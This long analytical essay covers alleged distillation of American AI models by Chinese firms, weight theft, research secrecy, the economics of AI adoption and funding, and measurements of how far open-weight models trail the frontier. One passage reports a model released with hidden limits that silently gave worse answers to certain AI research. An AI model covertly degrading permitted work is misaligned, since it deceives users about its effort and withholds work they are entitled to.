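American complaints began before 2026. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims, and Google described one attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek.

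In April a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). In September Anthropic named more firms and gave far larger numbers. EconoTimes lists the numbers by firm, and I have added a daily average because the periods differ.

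| Firm accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

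The two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile without more information. If both count the same kind of traffic, either the volume rose sharply, with more than 120 million exchanges between the end of the letter's count in June and the end of July, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba earlier traffic that it had missed or had not linked to anyone.

The US government supported the companies on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also inferred from the scale of the extraction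 that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

Alibaba did not immediately reply to a request for comment on Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), or to Reuters' later questions about its research. But the Chinese government has responded. Its embassy called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September the Ministry of Commerce said the advisory's claims were groundless and had no legal basis. A spokesperson quoted in Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard.

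Both sides agree that distillation is common and often legitimate. They disagree about covert, large-scale use that violates the American companies' terms of access. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private than in public. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they told American officials that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment, according to NDTV.

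Outsiders have not verified the numbers or the attribution to particular firms. The companies hold the records of who used their models, and Anthropic has reasons to stress the problem beyond wanting to stop it. It competes with the firms it accuses, and a memo from Fudan University (2026) points out that Anthropic also argued for American chip export controls in its February announcement. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, says that Anthropic's planned share sale depends partly on how well it can defend its lead. None of this makes the accusations false, and complaints from several companies and three agencies are better evidence than one company's alone.

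It is much less clear how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects estimated that the February exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on, used a comparable training set of 20 billion tokens. He therefore thought the data could meaningfully improve a model, but he did not consider it a crucial factor. He also dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, which was reasonable at the time, but the number later claimed for DeepSeek is 80 times as large.

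Measuring how much the Claude data helped would require training the same base model with and without it, which only the accused firms could do. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a rougher test. In October the company said they had cut the amount of data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes. If distillation from Claude was the main reason followers stayed close, their next models should fall further behind. The effect would appear late or not at all at a firm that already has a large stock of answers or can use another company's model.

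The safeguards forced some developers to change their software, and Anthropic said its filters could block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. A company could stop most distillation by selling only finished products and withdrawing the service that lets other developers build on its models. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will give up that business soon.

### Stolen weights and released ones

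Anyone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities without training anything, but still needs the hardware and engineering skill to run it. Copying a file the size of DeepSeek-V3, 671 gigabytes, would take about an hour and a half over a connection of one gigabit per second. The thief does not get the training data or the experience of the people who built the model, so the theft helps less with building the next one.

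In testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026, Mahmood treated espionage and economic theft as older dangers that exist alongside distillation. The Google indictment, however, concerned trade secrets and does not show that anyone has stolen a frontier model. Model weights have leaked from a restricted group before. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download.

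A leader gives up less by guarding its model weights than by most other forms of secrecy. Researchers can still exchange ideas without being able to copy a finished model, although strict access rules slow daily work. The leader also keeps its customers and its access to published research. But this protects only its own models, and a rival may deliberately release one that is almost as good.

The receiver of an openly released model doesn't even need the hardware to run it, because other companies will run it for a fee. Hindustan Times reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its open models and that the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. A user can start using the model within hours, and a developer can start training it further. The release may not include the data or the full recipe, so anyone who wants to build a successor from scratch still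 has much to work out.

### What secrecy can separate

A simple example shows what leaders would lose by keeping their research secret. Suppose the leader finds two useful ideas a year, each of four rivals finds one, and no two laboratories find the same idea.

| | Ideas the leader gains each year | Ideas each rival gains each year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the leader keeps secrets | 6 | 4 |
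| Everyone keeps secrets | 2 | 1 |

The leader does best when it alone is secretive, because it keeps learning from its rivals while they stop learning from it. If the rivals become secretive too, the frontier advances at a third of its former speed, and the leader's advantage grows by one idea a year instead of two. Real laboratories often make the same discovery independently, so sharing adds less than the example suggests. Secrecy therefore slows the field less, but it also keeps less from the followers.

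The current situation is closest to the middle row. American leaders publish little, while Chinese developers publish methods that the leaders can use. A reader of Interconnects pointed out that Anthropic can improve its own products by studying what the Chinese firms release. This arrangement may not last. Hindustan Times reported that the Chinese government was considering restricting foreigners' access to Chinese technology, possibly including downloads of open-weight models.

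Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its Mythos models is a recent test of secrecy. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that all the distillation campaigns Anthropic found from seven Chinese laboratories targeted generally available models, and that it saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. As far as Anthropic could tell, restricting access had prevented distillation of those two models. Even so, OpenAI had been close to a similar model from the start, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 within five months.

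Z.ai may have learned from the public Claude models, since Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to it in the weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared. This would be a serious problem for efforts to withhold only the dangerous skills. Mythos Preview's hacking ability grew out of general skills such as coding, which a public model needs in order to sell. A follower could learn those skills from the public model and then develop the hacking ability through its own training. If Z.ai instead relied mainly on its own research, better protection against distillation would have made little difference. The evidence doesn't show which happened, and it cannot show how much sooner GLM-5.3 would have arrived if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale.

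Secrecy also affects researchers with no ties to a rival. Google used to show users the reasoning that its Gemini models wrote before an answer, and outside scientists used it in early studies of reasoning. Google then hid the reasoning, probably in part because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects.

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with certain kinds of AI research. It estimated that these would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The affected requests were concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, those doing the kind of research that Anthropic had decided to limit. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to a model that silently gave worse answers to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Many researchers were angry, and Anthropic reversed the policy.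 In an apology that Willison reproduced, the company said it had chosen hidden limits because it could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner.

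## How slowly new technology is adopted, and how sales pay for the frontier

Z.ai took less than five months to publish a model comparable to one that Anthropic had kept off the market. Ordinary firms, though, often take years to start using a new technology regularly, even when anyone can buy it. This slow adoption limits how soon AI changes the economy and how much customers pay the companies that train the next model. A policy that keeps customers away might therefore slow the frontier too.

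### How long countries took

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when countries adopted 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity and personal computers, using data from 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They inferred each date from how growth in use changed over time. Use grows fastest soon after a technology arrives, so a country where it is still climbing steeply probably started late. For steam and motor merchant ships, the estimated dates are 1813 for the United States (25 years after the first American steamboat patent), 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

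The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years in the 2008 version of the study and 45 in Comin and Hobijn (2010). The median in the 2008 version was lower, at 35 years, because some very long lags pull up the average. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. This acceleration was about the same before and after 1950, so computers did not start it.

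For nearly a third of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology, the method put adoption more than ten years before the invention, so Comin and Hobijn dropped those results. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the approach to 31 technologies and 139 countries with newer data, and also found that lags have shortened. The average lag was 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. The paper also found that developing economies used the technologies they had adopted only about half as intensively as rich ones did.

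For AI, the first of these delays has almost disappeared, since a developer can offer a hosted model in many countries on the day of release. What remains is the spread among firms and people within each country. Economists have described this kind of spread with an S-shaped curve since Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957:

Y(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − h)))

Y is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by time t, M is the share who ever will, h is the date when half of those eventual adopters have adopted it, and r sets the speed of adoption. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of M takes about 4.4/r years, or nearly nine years at r = 0.5. A firm counts as an adopter whether it uses the technology once a week or all day, and that difference matters a good deal for AI.

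### Why factories waited for electricity

The best-known account of slow technology adoption is the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. Central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay that draws on David's work, electric lighting and motors did not reach 50 per cent diffusion until the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

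A factory built for steam or water power carried that power to its machines through heavy overhead shafts and belts. The cheapest way to electrify it was to use one motor to turn the shaft for a group of machines, which left the building and the work mostly unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then do without the shafts, spread out on a single floor, and place machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also change one department without stopping the rest.

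To get all this, an owner usually needed a new factory, and the old one still worked. Suppose the old plant makes an item for $10 in running costs, while a new electric plant would make it for $7, plus $5 for the building and machines. The old plant is already paid for, so the owner compares $10 with $12 and keeps the old plant, even though the new technology is better. Once the old plant wears out, replacing it would also add $5 an item, so the owner compares $15 with $12 and switches. Adoption therefore depended partly on how fast old factories wore out.

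Other conditions also had to change. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper in real terms between about 1914 and 1917, partly because political changes let the utilities escape regulation by town governments and build larger networks. Labour became expensive when mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70 per cent relative to general prices in ten years. Electrified plants were also easier to disrupt, so employers put more value on experienced workers who stayed.

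The gains came late and across most industries at once. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year on the same measure, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright credit the new labour market as well as the electric motor, so it is hard to say how much of a similar surge AI alone could produce, or when.

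David (1990) was writing with computers in mind, and cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the world's 50 million businesses used one in 1989, although the microprocessor was nearly twenty years old. A firm can try an AI model much more cheaply than it could rebuild a factory. But a firm that uses a chatbot to write the same reports faster hasn't reorganised its work, much like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shaft.

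### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model mainly speeds up the first. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology because of institutional obstacles. In law, opposing sides may both use AI to produce more work against each other without much benefit to society.

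Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep improving quickly, so they see no reason to revise their view each time a new model impresses or disappoints people. They conclude that governments should worry less about how fast capabilities develop and more about how people deploy them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that most claims of record-breaking adoption come from confusing access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but many of them were curious about a free product, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's account growth to 200 million took roughly another year. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, most used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion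 on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues, by contrast, that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch's is about how many people have started using AI and the other is about how much their work has changed.

Newer figures support this. The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. According to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied based on that survey, the share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in late September 2026. The Bureau has reworded its question, so the rise is approximate. AI use is well above average among large firms. Willison (2026) charted the results by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* and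 found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49.

If the rise in the Census figures follows an S-curve that ends with every firm using AI, r is about 0.5. Half of American firms would then use AI by the end of 2028, and 90 per cent by 2033. If only 60 per cent of firms ever find a use for it, half of all firms would be using it by the end of 2029. These forecasts rest on only two survey results, but either path would be much faster than factory electrification.

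Firms still use AI only lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In this sample 69 per cent of firms actively used AI, far above the Census figure, probably because the Census counts a shop with three employees the same as a large company. But the executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

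A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme found the same pattern. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 per cent used AI, up from 56 per cent in 2024, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most to adopt AI, so these figures may overstate adoption among small businesses as a whole.

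Even wide use adds little to productivity if it takes up few working hours. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave figures for the United States, where about 40 per cent of adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours on it. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The arithmetic behind this range appears to be

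gain = share of hours × improvement in those hours

with an improvement of about a quarter. A better model could raise the second number quickly, while the first depends on how firms organise their work.

So Narayanan and Kapoor are broadly right about the economy so far, though the share of firms using AI is growing faster than the comparison with electricity might suggest. Their argument also matters for competition between countries. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* argues that countries gain more from spreading a technology through their economies than from inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more chemical engineers and applied European discoveries across its industries. A country that protects its lead in frontier models could likewise gain less from AI than its rivals if its own firms hardly use the models.

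If firms start learning to use a new model only when they get access, withholding it for six months delays adoption by six months, even if most firms would not have used it for years. At the current rate of adoption, the share of firms using AI on any given date would be about four percentage points lower. The effect is much smaller if firms can keep learning with older models, as they can when a developer restricts only its newest one.

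### Misuse needs only a few capable users

Productivity statistics depend on what millions of workers do on an average day. Serious misuse depends on the few people who want to cause harm and are able to. Suppose one user in a million would carry out a serious attack if given a certain model, and that users act independently. With n users, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

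This is 0.1 per cent for a thousand users, 63 per cent for a million and nearly 100 per cent for ten million. The number of users can grow from a thousand to ten million without any firm reorganising anything, and a model could spread this widely without visibly affecting productivity.

The obstacles that slow firms also matter less to an attacker. A hospital that wants to use AI has to protect patients' records and answer for mistakes, whereas a criminal group can accept nine failed attacks if the tenth works.

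Narayanan and Kapoor reply that risks, like benefits, appear only when somebody deploys a technology. They point out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections and that this has not happened. Someone who wants to build a weapon may need materials and laboratory skill that no model supplies. These obstacles are much weaker for computer intrusion, where a model can carry out most of the attack and the attacker needs little besides computers.

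Slow adoption may even make such attacks more dangerous, because the defenders are ordinary organisations. A model can find a flaw in an afternoon, but a company with old software may take months to install the fix. If attackers start using a new model at once and most defenders adopt it as slowly as they adopt other technology, general release helps the attackers first. This was part of the case for giving selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Adoption statistics for firms are therefore a poor measure of how many attackers have a tool, but a somewhat better measure of how many defenders are ready for it.

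### What developers get from their customers

A developer pays for training with money from customers and from investors who expect to profit from customers later. In a simple form,

training budget = s × R + K

where R is what the developer earns after paying to serve its customers, s is the share of this that it spends on training, and K is money from outside. According to Epoch AI, the major AI companies together increased their annualised revenue more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, to several billion dollars. Restricting sales lowers R directly. It can also lower K before a single customer leaves, because investors pay for expected sales.

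Delaying a model's release loses a developer a lot of money because prices fall so quickly. If prices fell ninefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a developer that sold the same amount each month would earn about 60 per cent of a model's lifetime revenue in the first five months. In practice, sales usually grow as the price falls, so the share is lower. Still, a developer that holds a model back until a downloadable equivalent appears gives up the months when it could charge the most.

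Customers also supply information that developers need to improve their models. Narayanan argues that models have learned most of what they can from text on the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption slows innovation too. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades to develop this way. To improve a model for medical work, a developer needs to see real cases and real mistakes, and it will see few of either if it has few customers in medicine. A developer that sells widely therefore learns more, but its model's exchanges with customers can also help a follower distil the model.

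Competition pushes developers to release. Suppose two companies have equally good models and the market is worth $10 billion a year. If both sell, each earns $5 billion. If only one sells, it earns the whole $10 billion, and if neither sells, neither earns anything. So each company earns more by selling, whatever the other does. A rule that binds both removes the pressure between them, but not the pressure from a third company outside the rule.

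Developers sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure to release it. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, but the decision would have been much harder for a company with no other models to sell.

### Would fewer sales slow the frontier?

Opponents of export controls have long argued that restricting sales deprives research of money, and American computer makers complained of lost sales in the 1990s. Ezell and Foote (2019) made this argument in *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They argued that export sales pay for research into the next generation of products and take revenue away from foreign competitors. If a foreign firm can supply much the same product, a control barely delays the buyer and shifts research funds from the restricting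 country to its rivals.

After Congress found that two American companies had illegally passed sensitive data to China, the US government required licences for all exports of commercial satellites and related technology. Foreign buyers, including the European Space Agency, began to avoid American parts. A 2007 Defense Department study attributed $2.4 billion of lost sales between 2003 and 2006 to the controls. In a 2014 survey, nearly a third of the affected firms said they had changed their research spending to avoid developing controlled technologies. The controls did not prevent China from developing its own satellite industry.

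This is good evidence that controls can reduce a country's sales and redirect its research, but it doesn't show how much more slowly satellites improved. Ezell and Foote's forecast for emerging technologies, including AI, estimates lost sales and the number of jobs at risk but not the effect on research. They assumed that new controls would stop 5, 10 or 20 per cent of exports to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and calculated losses of $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion over five years. Even in the worst case, the first-year loss of $9.8 billion was only about 2 per cent of the affected industries' worldwide exports.

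The estimates by Ho, Denain and colleagues allow a rough calculation for AI, with capability rising by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute and the frontier by 0.55 points a year. If lost sales permanently cut a leader's training compute by a fraction c, the resulting delay in years is

delay = 0.168 × ln(1 / (1 − c)) / 0.55

A 20 per cent cut in its compute budget delays the leader by about 25 days, and a 50 per cent cut by about 11 weeks. The delays are short because compute budgets normally grow severalfold each year, so the leader soon makes up the loss.

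Stopping that growth would do much more damage. If a developer's compute stopped growing, its progress would fall by nearly half, from 0.55 points a year to the 0.3 that better algorithms alone provide. The 0.168 is a rough estimate, and the calculation ignores the compute that researchers need to discover better algorithms, so both effects could be larger. But it suggests that losing one foreign market matters much less than losing the growth in sales that pays for larger training runs.

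Controls on chips work less directly, because the chipmaker loses revenue first. If it spends less on research, hardware improves more slowly for everyone, including the AI developers the controls are supposed to protect. This would take several years to affect models.

### Paying for the frontier without many customers

A government could replace the lost money, just as governments paid for nuclear weapons without selling any. In Ezell and Foote's worst case, the first year's losses would cut research spending by about $2 billion if the affected firms spent a fifth of their sales on research. A large state could easily provide that much. Replacing all the revenue a developer would have earned from sales would cost far more, and the cost would keep rising as long as training runs grew. Government money also would not replace customer feedback.

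A developer could also charge a few approved customers a great deal. At Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens, 50 organisations would each have to spend $20 million a year, on 160 billion output tokens, to bring in $1 billion. A large bank might well pay that for a model that does work no other model can. Raising $10 billion from the same customers would take $200 million from each, and few organisations have that much suitable work.

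A rival's model also limits the price, because if a downloadable model does the job nearly as well, customers will pay only for the difference. That difference can stay valuable for long tasks but may be worth little for checking short pieces of code. Anthropic's restricted release is weak evidence that such releases can fund a frontier programme, since the company subsidised its customers' use.

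The most important alternative to selling access is for a developer to use its best model for its own AI research. It would still benefit from the model, and the chips that would have served customers could run experiments. In the calculation above, a developer whose compute had stopped growing would need algorithms to improve about 1.8 times as fast to keep up its old pace. Whether internal use can achieve this depends on what limits research. A good model may help a great deal if the limit is the time researchers spend writing code and running experiments. If the limit is the number of chips, the model will mostly produce more ideas than the company can test.

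Narayanan's point about learning from use also suggests that a developer that uses a model only for AI research will learn a lot about programming but much less about medicine or law. The developer could still build a model that is better at AI research, and that model might later need fewer examples to learn other kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI self-improvement would overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they concede that their whole argument is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve it.

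Internal use also requires someone to pay for the chips. Investors may accept a year or two without sales if they expect the developer to sell something much better afterwards. They are less likely to accept a permanent ban on selling, so internal use can more easily postpone the need for customers than remove it.

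## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The release of a comparable open-weight model limits what a developer can charge for its best model. Estimates from 2026 of how long such a model takes to appear range from two to ten months. The estimators measure different things, so they disagree less about the models than this range suggests.

### Counting back from a release

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to score as high on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and had a lag of 64 days when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026.

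Moonshot's model followed Anthropic's by 64 days. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the best downloadable model lagged by 93 days.

The lag on a given day keeps growing until someone publishes a new open-weight leader, and then it drops. If each new leader is ℓ days behind at release and the next one takes T days to arrive, the average over the whole period is

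average lag = ℓ + T/2

With a lag of 64 days at release and a new leader every 60 days, the lag averaged over every day is 94 days. Epoch AI now publishes this kind of average, so its figures will be higher than release-day figures for the same models on the same scale.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on the 27th. Raschka counts to the weights' release and gets 95 days. Counting to the hosted launch would shorten the lag by 11 days. That date makes sense for customers who only want a cheaper service, but anyone who wants to run the model unsupervised needs the weights.

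The leading American open-weight model on Raschka's list, Amazon Ergo, was further behind. Amazon published it on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached the same score. Without the Chinese releases, the lag on this index would have been about six months instead of three, assuming that Ergo did not depend on Chinese models and that no other developer outside China had published a better open-weight model.

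### Why eight points and four months do not match

Epoch AI has twice measured how far open-weight models trail frontier models on its Capabilities Index. For January 2023 to October 2025, it measured how much later open-weight models reached each score that both groups had reached. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average gap was 7 points. For the first five months of 2026, it compared the best open-weight model available each day with the frontier models' past scores, and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points.

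The 2026 figures of a four-month lag and an 8-point gap look inconsistent, because at 15 points a year, an 8-point gap means a lag of 6.4 months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines catching up. Each score is an estimate, so Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. An open model can therefore count as having caught up when it is probably still worse. Epoch calculates the gap in points by subtracting one best estimate from the other, without a similar allowance for uncertainty.

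When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. At 15 points a year, six months is 7.5 points, close to the measured 8. The statistical allowance therefore shortens the lag by about two months, or 2.5 points.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November, so on a strict count K2.6 was at least five months behind. But that two-point gap is small compared with K2.6's uncertainty range, which ran from 148 to 159. Four months is a fair estimate of when an open model might have caught up, but six is a better estimate of when one probably had. Six is also the fairer figure to compare with estimates like Raschka's that don't allow for noise.

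The rise in the estimate from 3.5 months to four is no evidence that the lag grew, because four is well within the earlier interval and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. The gap also changes quickly, and by 1 September it had fallen to five points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which used Epoch's data.

### One model, several lags

When estimates cover different models, differences between them may come from either the models or the measures. Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, so it can be used to compare measures on a single model. yaroslavvb (2026) placed it on another Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The British and American government institutes ran their own tests, including those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

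| Scale | Closed model with a similar score | Lag of GLM-5.2 at release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| All tests together (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

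Open-weight models lag furthest behind the frontier on the longest tasks. An attack on one of AISI's simulated networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight than the results from its 70 short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

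CAISI's overall figure comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving the same task. This scale lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests, but the result depends on which tests CAISI includes. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that has models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On one set of school mathematics problems, they scored 99 and 100.

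Some of the difference between the two software tests may come from training on public problems. Some probably comes from difficulty, since a test shows little difference between models when most of them get nearly full marks. CAISI's May estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier also drew on two unpublished or partly protected tests, including PortBench.

*How far behind are open models?*, a larger comparison by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. For each benchmark, it sets a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first passing each score and an open model doing so. The recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

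This method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's, even on the same test, because one release can close gaps with several closed models at once. In a discussion under the post, its writers agreed that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a suitable score on one puzzle benchmark, would close a gap of five months with some closed models and eight or nine months with others. Raschka's method would record only the shortest gap. But the WeirdML team applied the same rule to public and private tests, so the rule cannot explain the difference in lag between them.

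Kimi K3 varied even more from task to task. According to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Moonshot launched it a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. K3 beat both in front-end coding, where people vote on websites without knowing which model built them. On a test of work in a computer terminal, it scored 88.3 against Sol's 88.8. On professional work such as reports and analysis, it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5, which means Fable 5 would win about 63 per cent of comparisons. Mozilla, which collected these last results, notes that vendors ran most of the tests themselves.

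The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American evaluation of offensive hacking found K3 well behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. CAISI cautioned that its overall cyber estimate for K3 rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In mid-October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, a later release, was six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index. What that lag means depends on the date it is counted from. Six to seven months before mid-October is roughly when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release is February, when Opus 4.6 came out.

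### Measuring by the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures capability by how long a task would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models trail by about 4.4 months. In its fit, the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the ratio between closed and open is

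2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, as Opus 4.6 roughly could, the best open model should manage one of about seven hours. If horizons instead double every four months, the rate scaling01 gives, the same lag implies that the closed model's horizon is 2.1 times the open model's.

Mozilla also found that open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast deserves little weight, since METR has tested few open models and Mozilla describes its own calculation as a simplified reproduction. A commenter under the WeirdML post noted that the latest Chinese model METR had tested was Kimi K2, from November 2025, with a horizon of 58 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier, had about the same horizon.

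### Is the lag getting shorter?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, objects to using one set of benchmarks for the whole history, arguing that each benchmark is useful only for models of its own period. Developers improve their models until nearly all of them pass a test, which then no longer separates good models from better ones. Old models have the opposite problem on new tests. Models from 2023, yaroslavvb notes, score so low on an index of today's hard benchmarks that their ranking is mostly noise.

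Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and give each its own tests. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and settings available when each open model came out. Within an era, the gap opens each time a leading laboratory makes an advance, then closes as others work out how it did so. In each new era, open models matched the era's first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

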